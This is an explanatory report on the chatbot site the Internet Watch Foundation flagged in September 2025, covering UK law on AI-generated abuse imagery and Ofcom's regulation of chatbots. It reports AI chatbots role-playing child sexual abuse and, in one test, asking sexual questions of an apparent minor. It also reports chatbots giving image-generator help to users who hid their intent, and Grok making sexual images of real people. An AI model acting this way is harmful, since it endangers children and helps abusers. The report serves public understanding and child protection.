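# The chatbot site reported by the Internet Watch Foundation in September 2025, and UK regulation of AI chatbots

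## The Internet Watch Foundation, AI-generated abuse imagery and the law in 2025

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK charity whose hotline finds images and videos of child sexual abuse online and gets them taken down. In September 2025 it reported a website where AI characters role-played the sexual abuse of children, and which also displayed illegal AI-generated images. Parliament had banned such images long before generative AI existed. The legal status of the conversations was less clear, because the criminal law on indecent images does not cover text and it was unclear how far the Online Safety Act 2023, the UK's main law on internet services, applied to chatbots.

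Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) here means images and videos that are illegal under UK law. AI CSAM is CSAM made wholly or partly with generative AI.

### How the hotline works

Members of the public report web addresses that worry them to the IWF, and its analysts also search for material themselves. Very few hotlines in the world have authority to do this, according to *Harm without limits* (2026), the charity's third report on AI imagery. Under-18s in the UK can report sexual pictures of themselves through a separate service, Report Remove. IWF analysts assess the picture, and the helpline Childline supports the child.

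An analyst opens the page, decides whether anything on it is illegal under UK law and, if so, grades how severe it is. A report is "actioned" once the analyst has confirmed illegal material and begun steps to remove it. Companies can use the IWF's URL List to block offending pages and its Hash List of digital fingerprints to recognise known images when somebody uploads them again. According to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), analysts confirmed CSAM in 312,030 reports in 2025, 7% more than the year before.

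The IWF has legal permission to view, assess and keep abuse imagery, but it can categorise only photographs and images that look like photographs. It does not normally assess audio on its own. Analysts do come across text. In February 2024, a report from the public led them to a manual of more than 210 pages on extorting pictures from children. But the severity grades describe what an image depicts, so analysts cannot apply them to a written conversation, however abusive.

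In 2025 the law also prevented the IWF from testing what images a chatbot site would produce, so it could only record what the site displayed. Making an indecent image of a child is a crime even if a computer generates it, so an analyst who tested an image generator by typing in requests could commit an offence if it produced such an image.

### Character chatbots and image generators

A character chatbot plays a persona, written by the site or by a user, throughout a conversation. Character.AI and Replika are well-known services that offer them. Some of their characters are fictional figures or celebrities, and users design others for themselves as friends or romantic partners.

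The site's chatbots run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a passage plausibly. The site gives the model the conversation so far and a description of the character, and the model writes the character's next line. A new character needs only a new description, so one site can offer thousands of characters without training its own model.

Pictures come from a different kind of system, usually a diffusion model. According to the review *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025), the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, steering towards visual concepts that match a written prompt. A website can join the two systems by passing text from the chat to the image model and showing the result in the chat window, so the user sees one character who both talks and sends pictures.

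Developers can make such a system refuse to produce abuse imagery, chiefly by filtering the image model's training data and checking its output, but not all do. Removing known CSAM from the training data is not enough by itself, because a model trained on innocent pictures of children and sexual images of adults may be able to combine the two. The IWF says some services now advertise both sexualised conversation with a child character and image generation on the same platform. It received its first reports of AI CSAM on chatbot services in June 2025.

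An illegal picture on a site like this could have come from the operator, a user who created a character, or a generator responding to a request. It is illegal under the criminal law on images whatever its source.

### The criminal law on images

In September 2025, AI-generated child abuse imagery was mainly covered by two statutes, and which one applied depended on how realistic the image was. Section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to take, make or distribute an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, meaning anyone under 18. A pseudo-photograph is an image that looks like a photograph, however it was made, so the Act covers realistic AI output.

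*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) describes the possession offence in section 1 of the Act as possession with a view to distributing or showing the image. This is more accurate than the IWF's report, which lists possession among the section 1 offences without qualification. Simple possession is also a crime, but under the Criminal Justice Act 1988.

Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. It covers images that nobody would mistake for a photograph, such as cartoons, drawings and obvious computer graphics. In 2025 analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated items as realistic and only 82 as prohibited images.

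For photographs and pseudo-photographs, courts and the IWF use three grades of severity from the Sentencing Council, the body that writes sentencing guidelines for England and Wales:

| Grade | What the image depicts |
|---|---|
| Category A | Penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, or sadism |
| Category B | Sexual activity without penetration |
| Category C | Any other indecent image of a child |

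Category C is the least severe grade, but a Category C image is no less illegal than a Category A one.

Making, possessing or distributing AI CSAM was already a crime when the IWF reported the chatbot site. But in a 2024 survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent abuse, 40% of UK adults thought AI CSAM was legal or were unsure.

Offenders train ordinary image models further so that they produce abuse imagery, sometimes of a particular child. The resulting file contains numbers, not pictures, and neither Act made it illegal to own such a file. In February 2025 the government announced an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying such a model, but Parliament was still considering it that September, and it became law only in 2026.

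These laws all apply to individuals who make or keep images. The Online Safety Act instead places duties on companies that run certain services, including search engines and sites where users can share content with one another. Since March 2025, these services have had to reduce the risk of illegal content and remove it when it appears (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing). Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine companies or ask a court to have a site blocked.

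### How much AI imagery the IWF has found

The IWF publishes separate counts of webpages, reports, images and videos, which do not all rise and fall together. In July 2025 the IWF (2025) announced that it had found AI CSAM on 210 webpages between 1 January and 30 June, up from 42 in the same six months of 2024. The Japan Times (2025) also gives 42 as the figure for the first half of 2024, not the full year. Analysts found 1,286 AI videos in the first half of 2025, up from two a year earlier, and graded 1,006 of the 1,286 as Category A.

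The IWF counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). They came from 491 reports, up from 193 in 2024 (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*). Of these items, 3,443 were videos, while analysts had seen only 13 AI videos in 2024. About 65% of the AI videos were Category A, compared with 43% of the other illegal videos analysts saw in 2025.

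The IWF reports that video grew by 26,385%, a figure that mostly reflects how close to zero the 2024 number was. Excluding videos, the 2025 total was 4,586 still images. The 14% rise in the overall total implies roughly 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills. On those figures, the number of AI stills that analysts confirmed fell by about a third in 2025, and video accounts for the whole increase in the total.

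On 5 October 2026, Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that IWF figures showed 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. (The IWF's own annual totals give 4,586 for 2025, which makes the rise 38%.) These figures cover still images only. Girls appeared in 98% of the images where analysts recorded age and sex, most of the children looked between seven and 13, and the IWF (2026) said that some were under two. The increase is real and steep, but 2025 was a low year, and the first half of 2026 produced nearly as many stills as all of 2024.

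Reports of suspected faked imagery through Report Remove have also increased. By the end of June 2026, analysts had acted on 268 such reports from young people, compared with 221 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that these figures include any kind of image editing, not only AI.

The IWF's counts probably do not closely track the amount of AI CSAM in existence. Only 491 of the hotline's 312,030 reports, fewer than two in a thousand, involved AI CSAM. But analysts label an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates it, and the over-polished look that once gave these images away had largely gone by 2025, so some synthetic images must be included in the ordinary totals. The IWF also cannot see what people generate on their own computers or exchange over encrypted networks. And because analysts search for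 material as well as receiving reports, the counts can change when they search in different places. The figures are good evidence that realistic AI video went from rare to routine within about a year, but much weaker evidence for any particular rate of growth.

### Whether synthetic material makes abuse more likely

Part of the IWF's case against AI CSAM is that the material normalises abuse, strengthens sexual interest in children and may raise the risk that a viewer goes on to abuse a child. For some of this, the charity cites the review by Ó Ciardha, a researcher at the University of Kent, and two colleagues, a former head of child safety at Google and a data scientist at Thorn, a child-safety non-profit. The review has no new data and gathers research papers, charity and police reports and news stories. It relies heavily on earlier IWF reports, so the review and the IWF should not count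 as independent sources.

Much of the harm from AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) does not depend on how viewers behave after seeing it. Offenders use AI to make new images of children whose abuse is already on record, and to turn innocent photographs of other children into sexual ones. Blackmailers use fake images to threaten children. LAION-5B, a widely used set of training images, contained links to real CSAM. Investigators lose time working out whether the child in a picture exists and needs rescuing. These harms are well documented and are enough to answer the argument that AI CSAM has no victims, at least where a real child's likeness or a real abuse image was used to make it.

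The evidence for the behavioural claim is weaker. Ó Ciardha and colleagues propose two routes into offending. In the first, a user of legal pornography grows tolerant of it and moves on to more extreme material, with synthetic CSAM as an intermediate step. In the second, a person who is attracted to children but has held back, out of conscience or fear of the law, comes to see synthetic images as a safe exception and gradually loses that restraint. Both are plausible, but the review relies mainly on studies of people who use CSAM in general, and most of those studies predate today's image generators.

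The most direct of these is a 2022 survey by Insoll and colleagues, who questioned CSAM users anonymously on the dark web. Those who viewed material more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought contact with children. The IWF also cites a related 2021 survey in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought such contact after viewing CSAM, and it concludes that the link is clear. The surveys show a clear association, but they cannot establish whether viewing drives the behaviour. The respondents chose to take part, there was no comparison group, and a person who already wants contact with children is likely to view more CSAM.

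Similar doubts apply to figures from Stop It Now, a UK helpline for people worried about their own behaviour. Of the callers who said they had accessed AI-generated images, 91% had also seen images of real children. This counts against the hope that synthetic images simply replace real ones, at least among people who call a helpline, but it does not show which kind callers saw first.

Some evidence points the other way. In a 2011 study of the Czech Republic, Diamond and colleagues found that wider access to pornography, including CSAM, coincided with lower rates of sexual offending, including child abuse. The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri argued in 2018, before the current technology, that computer-generated material involving no real child might not be harmful in itself and might give some people an outlet that prevents abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that the Czech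 data come from a natural experiment and are hard to interpret. That is fair, but a reader who discounts the Czech study for this reason should also discount the dark web surveys. Their better reply, to Moen and Sterri, is that a therapeutic substitute would need limits and supervision, whereas people use AI CSAM privately and without limit, often among others who encourage them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues leave open whether some carefully controlled material, distinct from AI CSAM, could ever help a patient.

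They also concede that evidence directly linking harm-minimising beliefs to offending is "scant", but argue that anyone who calls AI CSAM harmless must prove it. That seems right as a rule for lawmakers, given what is at stake for children, but it leaves unknown whether these beliefs have any effect on offending, and how large that effect might be.

The evidence on chatbots is thinner still. The review mentions them only in passing, as one way of making synthetic material more emotionally engaging, and cites no research on how acting out abuse with a responsive character affects the user.

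## What analysts found on the site and how it was reported

The IWF first heard of the site from a member of the public. When analysts looked at it, most of the pictures were manga-style cartoons, some of adults and some of children, and none was actionable. Drawings can be illegal under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, and the IWF has not explained why these were not. Later, at the same address on the open web, analysts found pictures that looked more like photographs, some of which showed child sexual abuse. Between 1 June and 7 August 2025, analysts actioned 17 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material on the site.

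This account comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025), a press release of 22 September, and mostly from an analyst who appears there under the pseudonym Jeff. According to Jeff, analysts believed that the site had two versions, one apparently lawful and one criminal, and that only some visitors saw the criminal one. The operators may instead have changed the site between the analysts' visits. But by March 2026 the IWF was describing the hidden section as a fact, and two versions seem more likely. If there were two, a web host or regulator who opened the address after a complaint could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

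### The site's features

The site appeared to offer legal chatbots for adults. The operators had made some of the characters and users had made others. In a hidden section, several characters would simulate the sexual abuse of a child with the user.

A preview page described the characters and showed illegal images as the user chose between them. The IWF's 2026 report adds that analysts found more illegal images behind the chat window and in the characters' picture galleries. Users could also generate more images. Chat was free for a limited time, and unlimited access then required a subscription. The site advertised voice calls as an upcoming feature. The IWF did not say how many characters the hidden section held, which of them users had written, or how many people paid.

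### The figures

According to the IWF's release, 94% of the material was Category C, the least severe grade, and 82% featured children aged 11 to 13. These percentages correspond to 16 and 14 of the 17 reports. One report showed a child aged between seven and ten. The IWF's statement that some images showed children "as young as seven" seems to rest on that report, and seven is the lowest age in its estimated range. The IWF did not give the grade of the one report outside Category C, or the age group in the remaining two.

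In *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*, a blog post published the same day, IWF communications director Emma Hardy (2025) wrongly combined the two percentages, writing that 94% of the reports were Category C images of children aged 11 to 13. That would be 16 reports, but only 14 showed children of that age. Since just one report fell outside Category C, either 13 or 14 reports (76% or 82%) fit both descriptions.

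The Guardian, which had covered the story a day earlier, put the number of images at 17. The IWF, however, counts each webpage as one report. According to a note to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), a page may contain one or more images, and one is enough for the charity to act. If any of the pages held more than one image, the total was higher than the Guardian's figure.

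The site accounted for only 17, or about 3.5%, of the 491 reports involving AI CSAM that the hotline dealt with in 2025. These reports were also less severe than most. According to the same government note, 56% of the AI images and videos found between January and October 2025 were in Category A, but at most one of the site's 17 reports could have been in that category. The IWF publicised the case because its analysts had not previously found such images connected to chatbots.

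### What the IWF could establish

The firmest finding is that the site displayed illegal images, since judging images is the analysts' job. Metadata in the image files is also good evidence of how they were made. It included the text prompts, and analysts judged from the wording that the writer wanted CSAM and could not have produced it by accident. Investigators do not always have this metadata, because people who make such images can remove it.

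The prompts do not show who wrote them or which software produced the pictures, which could have come from the operators, a user or the site's own generator. The IWF's release said users could generate more images "similar to the criminal material already on display", but the IWF had not established what the generator would produce. Its analysts did not generate any abuse imagery during the investigation, and its 2026 report says the charity was "unable to test and confirm" whether the chatbots themselves produced CSAM. The report classifies the case as "chatbot-hosted CSAM", and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

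The evidence that the role-play was intended is stronger. The characters' descriptions offered sexual scenarios with children, which leaves little doubt that their creators intended it. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, said that the chatbots were "deliberately created" for this purpose. But users wrote some of the characters, so this evidence alone does not prove that the operators knew about all of them. The hidden section is better evidence against the operators, because a user who adds a character cannot normally make the whole site look different to different visitors.

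The IWF did not publish any conversations with the characters, so outsiders cannot tell how readily the characters took part or whether any refused. Other organisations have tested text conversations on mainstream services. The IWF's 2026 report cites a finding by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, that a chatbot could be led into role-playing the abuse of underage boys. It also cites a test on Character.AI in which a chatbot asked sexual questions of a tester posing as a 15-year-old girl. These results make the IWF's description plausible, but they come from different services and are not evidence about the images.

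### The legal bar on testing

The legal risk that kept the IWF from testing the site's image generator also faces companies that want to check their own products. According to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2025), these companies could not identify when safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the government telling the House of Lords on 27 November 2025 that public safety organisations as well as developers faced "significant legal jeopardy".

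The government had announced a remedy on 12 November, seven weeks after the IWF publicised the site. It proposed a defence for authorised testers and named the charity as a possible tester. The proposal extended a power already in the Crime and Policing Bill, which let ministers authorise tests of tools for generating child abuse images. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible for the amendments, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that the new version also covered other kinds of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming, along with extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

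Parliament enacted the proposal as sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test technology for either of two purposes:

- to investigate whether somebody may have made or adapted it to create prohibited material, or to help create it;
- to find out whether people could use it in that way, whatever its makers intended.

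Ministers mostly spoke about the second purpose and about developers checking models before release, but the first purpose fits a suspect website better. The defence can also cover text. The offences it may cover, listed in section 112, include publishing obscene articles and sending indecent messages over a public network, as well as making and possessing indecent images of children. Regulations could therefore protect an analyst who got a chatbot to produce abusive text, if producing or passing on that text would otherwise be a crime.

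The Act leaves most of the practical arrangements to the regulations. Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. They may also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. The Home Office argued that the rules would need to change as AI developed, and that ministers should be able to approve new testers quickly. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to work out how to prevent leaks of illegal material and look after the researchers.

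The two sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to create the defence by regulations, so it is not yet available. Under section 252 of the Act, both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, and ministers must then authorise each tester. There is no public sign that ministers have made any regulations. Until they do, analysts who find a similar site face much the same legal risk as in 2025.

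If the defence had existed that summer, the IWF might have learned whether the site's generator would produce CSAM, but it would still not have known who made the images already on display. Testing the generator would also have created new illegal images on a computer belonging to the suspects. This problem hardly arises when a company tests its own model, but the conditions attached to authorisations will need to address it if testers are to examine live websites.

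### Servers, ownership and referral

The Guardian reported that the site ran on servers in the United States, that its owner appeared to be based in China, and that it received 60,000 visits in July 2025. The IWF's release contains none of these details. The traffic figure presumably covers the whole site, including visits by people who saw only the lawful version, and one person can make many visits, so it does not show how many people found the hidden section.

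UK police can pursue people in Britain who make or possess the images, but they need help from other countries to seize a server in the United States or question an owner in China. According to the Guardian, the IWF referred the site to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that collects reports of child sexual exploitation and passes them to police. In its release, the IWF says only that it shared its findings with law enforcement.

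According to the IWF's 2026 report, US federal prosecutors can use the laws on child sexual abuse material against someone who produces an AI image of a real child, but need obscenity law if the image is entirely synthetic. UK law on indecent images makes no such distinction. In the US, obscenity is probably harder to prove for images of nudity and posing, which made up nearly all of the 17 reports, than for images of sexual acts.

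The outcome of the case is not known. Analysts had begun taking steps to remove the material, but the IWF did not say in its release, its blog or the chatbot chapter of its 2026 report whether the images came down. It also did not report that anyone had blocked the site or that police had made arrests. Helen Rance, a deputy director at the National Crime Agency, commented in the release on the law and the agency's work in general but did not mention an investigation of this site. Police often do not discuss open cases, so the lack of news does not mean that nobody acted.

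### The press coverage

The Guardian published its story on Sunday 21 September 2025, and the IWF published its release and blog the next day. The Guardian was reporting the charity's findings, so its story does not independently confirm them. It mainly added details of the site's hosting, ownership and traffic and of the American referral, and it also included a comment from Ofcom about the Online Safety Act.

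The release gave a fuller account of the investigation, including the breakdown by severity and age, the evidence from the metadata and an assurance that analysts had generated no abuse imagery. In it, the IWF and the NSPCC, a children's charity, also demanded new law. Hardy's blog added little about the site but disclosed that Hardy had chaired a meeting of experts on chatbots in July, where they discussed whether the Online Safety Act could deal with the risks. The IWF was therefore already working on chatbots as a policy problem while its analysts were still acting on reports from the site.

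Other coverage was brief and derivative. MLex, a news service for specialists in regulation, issued a one-paragraph summary on the Monday afternoon with the IWF's statement attached. The summary, *AI-generated child sexual abuse material found on chatbots, UK foundation says* (2025), said this was the first time anyone had identified AI CSAM on chatbots, but the IWF had claimed only that it was the first time for its own analysts. SACPA, a UK safeguarding body, published a notice the same day. *Rise in AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (2025) presents the intent behind the prompts as something the metadata shows, but according to the IWF's release, the metadata contained the prompts and analysts inferred the intent from them. Both summaries also refer to a single chatbot, though the IWF had described several.

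These are small slips, and neither summary added any facts about the site. The IWF did not name the site, which avoided advertising it but made the findings hard for other newsrooms to check. Almost everything publicly known about the site therefore comes from the charity. The exceptions are the Guardian's details of the site's servers, owner and traffic, some of which may also have come from the IWF.

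### Later findings on chatbots

The IWF's analysts have since found people on dark web forums discussing how to use mainstream chatbots for technical help with image generators that run on a user's own computer. Some had obtained that help by concealing what they wanted to make, according to the IWF's 2026 report. In these cases the chatbot made it easier to create an illegal image with another program but did not produce one itself.

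According to the same report, analysts had also found chatbot pages on the open web that displayed actionable images of confirmed victims of child sexual abuse. The IWF gave no number or dates, and it did not say whether the pages belonged to the site it had reported in September or whether the images were photographs or AI-made likenesses. This discovery was more serious because investigators already knew that these were real children who had been abused, which the IWF had not said of any child in the original 17 reports.

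## Whether the Online Safety Act covered the site, and Ofcom's position

The Online Safety Act probably applied to the site, because users could make characters for other users to talk to. But the Act's duties on illegal material apply to only some of a site's content. They covered any illegal pictures that users had posted with their characters, but probably not pictures that the operators had posted. An image that the generator made for one user fell outside these duties unless other users could see it. Ofcom and a legal scholar have interpreted the Act differently on private conversations with user-made characters.

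### The three routes into the Act

The Act covers a chatbot if it is, or is part of, a user-to-user service, a search service or a service that publishes pornographic content.

A user-to-user service is one where a user can encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there. According to Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, a service qualifies if this is possible, even if the user the content came from did not mean to share it and nobody else has looked at it. Sites where users can only comment on the operator's own content are exempt, but the exemption does not cover a site that lets users publish characters.

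Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) summarises the duties that Part 3 of the Act places on providers of user-to-user services. Providers must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds, including CSAM, and remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it. They must also give users an easy way to report illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must assess and reduce the risks to them. The duties on illegal content were in force throughout the weeks when the IWF was acting on reports about the site.

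A search service lets people search more than one website or database. A chatbot that looks up live web pages to answer a question can qualify, and Part 3 then covers what users encounter in the search results. It is uncertain what counts as a chatbot's search results. The Act defines search results as content presented "in response to a search request made by the user", and Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, doubts whether this includes pages that a chatbot looks up on the user's behalf. Winston Taylor notes that the definition does not require results to reproduce somebody else's page, so a summary written by the chatbot could count. The question matters for services like ChatGPT but hardly for the reported site, since the IWF did not say that its characters searched the web.

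Part 5 of the Act applies to providers that publish or display pornography themselves, and Ofcom says this includes services whose AI tools can generate it. These providers must use "highly effective" age checks so that children cannot normally see the pornography. As Rei-Anderson notes, Part 5 requires little else. A provider could meet this duty while its chatbot made abuse images for adults, although making them would still be a crime.

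Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains in a note that the Part 5 duties apply to pornography "in image, video or audio form". A chatbot that only produces text is therefore outside Part 5, however explicit the text is. This is easy to miss in Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), where the list of exempt chatbots refers only to those that "cannot generate pornographic content". The site advertised voice calls, and sexual role-play on those calls could have come under Part 5.

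### Four ways of using a chatbot

| Case | Illegal content duties | Age checks |
|---|---|---|
| A user makes a character and shares it with others | Apply to the character's description and pictures; disputed for its replies in a private chat | Required if there are pornographic images, video or audio |
| The operator makes the character | Probably do not apply to what the character displays or writes | Required if there are pornographic images, video or audio |
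| One user has a private, text-only role-play | Do not apply, except perhaps where another user made the character | Not required for the text |
| A chatbot generates images for one user | Do not apply unless other users can see the images | Required if the images are pornographic |

The dispute over a shared character's replies comes from Ofcom's statement in its 2024 letter that the Act regulates any text, images or videos created by "user chatbots" as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson finds this questionable because the illegal content duties cover only content that another user may encounter, and a reply in a private chat goes to one person.

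The answer seems to depend on who is using the chatbot as a tool. Winston Taylor explains that, under section 55(4)(a), content from an automated tool counts as the content of the user who applied the tool. If the character's creator applies it, the replies are the creator's content and the person chatting is another user who encounters them, which would support Ofcom. If the person chatting applies it by typing messages, no other user sees the result and Rei-Anderson is right. In an ordinary chat, it seems more natural to say that the person chatting applies the tool, since the creator is absent and may not know the conversation is happening. The case for treating the creator as the one applying it is stronger where the creator wrote the character specifically to act out abuse and it does so.

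Even if the replies count as user-generated content, the provider has to act on them only if they are illegal. Most crimes require a state of mind as well as an act, and a chatbot has no intentions in the legal sense. Winston Taylor notes that the Act allows a bot's content to amount to an offence but does not settle whose state of mind matters. This matters less for images, because possessing an indecent image of a child is itself a crime. For a typed role-play, a moderator would have to identify an offence and then decide whether the intention was that of the creator, the operator or the person chatting.

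The Act's duties on user-to-user services concern what users post, so they may not cover characters made by the operator. Winston Taylor concludes that the output of accounts the provider controls is not user-generated, whether a person or a chatbot writes it. Two identical pictures could therefore be treated differently under the Act if a user uploaded one and the operator uploaded the other.

### Which parts of the site the Act covered

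The reported site combined all four cases. On Ofcom's reading, it was a user-to-user service because it had user-made characters. Winston Taylor takes the same view of Girlfriend GPT, whose users can share characters. The firm contrasts this with Replika, where users interact only with an AI companion and not with each other.

A foreign site must also have links with the UK. Under section 4 of the Act, a site has such links if a significant number of people in the UK use it, if it targets UK users, or if people in the UK can use it and its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. Analysts in Britain found illegal images at the site's ordinary web address, so the site might have met the last test even with few British visitors.

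The pictures on the preview page and in the characters' galleries were visible to anybody who reached the hidden section. If users had posted them, the operators had a duty under Part 3 to remove them once they knew about them. If the operators had posted them, Part 3 probably did not apply, and Part 5 required only age checks. The IWF could not establish who had made the pictures, so its findings do not show which duties the operators broke. Images from the site's own generator were outside Part 3 unless other users could see them, for example in a gallery.

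As a perverse result, the more of the illegal material the operators made themselves, the less of it Part 3 covered. They would still have been committing crimes, so this gap restricted Ofcom more than the police. The gap was wider for the conversations, because the criminal law on indecent images does not cover text either.

### How Ofcom's position developed

Ofcom wrote its letter of 8 November 2024 after the death of a US teenager who had grown attached to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. It had also learned that people were using a chatbot platform to imitate two dead children, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. In the letter, Ofcom interpreted the Act broadly and reminded providers what it already covered. In later statements, Ofcom put more emphasis on what the Act left out.

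In November 2025, two months after Ofcom's comment in the Guardian's story about the site, MLex reported that Ofcom had admitted chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area (Figueiredo, 2025). Mark Bunting, a senior Ofcom official, described the regulator's approach as "case by case".

Ofcom said in its explainer of 18 December 2025 that a chatbot is unregulated if people can interact only with the chatbot, not other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Because a chatbot must meet all three conditions, fairly few are wholly exempt. But a chatbot that fails one of them does not come under every duty in the Act. For example, one that can make pornographic pictures for a single user needs only age checks.

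Ofcom (2026) made this explicit on 3 February, in a statement about the chatbot Grok. It said that the Act does not cover everything an in-scope chatbot generates, and that a one-to-one exchange with no web search and no sharing with other users is outside Part 3. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 letter if another user made the character, a case the statement did not address. The December explainer had referred readers to the letter for more detail, so providers had reason to think that both applied.

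Later in the year Ofcom began to refer to new legislation. In an open letter of 28 August, Ofcom (2026) told providers that the government intended to keep under-18s off chatbot services that primarily offer sexualised content. Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) on 22 October, the first of the reviews that the Act requires at least every three years. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running record of developments by the law firm Reed Smith, Ofcom recommended adding content about body stigma and depression to the material that services must protect children from. It did not recommend adding AI chatbot content, because new legislation might deal with it.

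A new category would have made little difference to a site like the one the IWF reported, because these categories concern what children see on services the Act already covers, but the complaint was that adults could use the site to view abuse images and act out abuse. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), published on 24 November, brings together its research on how people in the UK use AI companions.

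### The investigations of X and Novi

Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it through an account on the social network X or as a separate service, and in January 2026 this distinction determined what Ofcom could investigate. People were reportedly using the Grok account on X to create and share sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. By 15 January, according to Ofcom (2026), X said it had introduced measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of people.

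X is a user-to-user service, so Part 3 covers images that people share there, whatever software made them. Ofcom said in February that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by the standalone Grok service, and that it was instead considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks.

Ofcom used its legal powers to demand information from X. It also announced a behavioural audit, in which its researchers would examine X and Grok using accounts and devices managed by Ofcom (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*). On 14 October 2026 Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts without age verification could reach age-restricted pornography in certain conditions, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside X's duties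 concerning children without making a finding. After nine months the investigation was still open, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision on whether X had broken the law.

Novi runs Joi.com, which offers AI character companions and is more like the site the IWF reported. In late 2025 it had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Ofcom began investigating Novi on 15 January, according to its *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026). It suspects that Novi lacked adequate age checks and had not properly assessed whether children could access the service.

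Ofcom opened the case under sections 12 and 36, in Part 3 of the Act, so it seems to regard Joi.com as a user-to-user service and not just a publisher of pornography. But it is not investigating whether the characters produce illegal material. Ofcom has not announced an outcome.

Age checks were also the issue in an earlier case, against the provider of an AI "nudification" site, which makes clothed people in photographs appear naked. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* concerned the apparent lack of these checks, under section 81 in Part 5. The checks keep children from using such a site but don't protect the people in the photographs. Ofcom had fined the provider by January 2026, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*.

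### Enforcement against a foreign operator

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but collecting the money is much harder. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee, reported on 6 October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed.

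Most of the providers in Ofcom's early cases were small and based overseas. To recover a debt from a company with no UK assets, Ofcom has to find people to serve papers on and property to pursue, and a foreign court may not recognise a British judgment. Griffiths wrote that some companies have deliberately incorporated in places that require them to register little information. Others dispute Ofcom's authority. The message board 4chan, for example, denies that Ofcom has jurisdiction over internet services based in the United States, Rei-Anderson notes. The reported site used American servers and its owner was apparently in China, so Ofcom would have faced most of these difficulties.

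In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw their services from a site, or internet providers to block access to it from the UK. These orders do not depend on the operator's cooperation. An order to payment companies might have worked well against the reported site, which charged for unlimited chat.

But Ofcom must show that a breach is continuing, and the court must find the order proportionate. Griffiths explained that a service can avoid an order by going offline or blocking UK visitors, even if it could easily return. Even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. That evidence is harder to gather when a site shows its illegal section only to some visitors. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow pre-emptive orders, orders for unpaid fines, and orders that expand to cover copies of a site at new addresses.

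Ofcom sometimes gets results without going to court. First Time Videos, a pornography provider, paid an £80,000 fine for inadequate age checks and blocked UK users, according to Reed Smith. Blocking UK users is a reasonable way to stop British children seeing legal pornography, but a poor remedy for CSAM because the material would remain available everywhere else.

### The November 2026 codes

Ofcom's codes of practice describe measures that providers can take to meet their duties. On 16 November 2026 the government laid before Parliament changes to four of these codes, along with a new code on proactive technology. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), a minister's statement to the Commons, describes what the changes and the new code would mean for user-to-user and search services.

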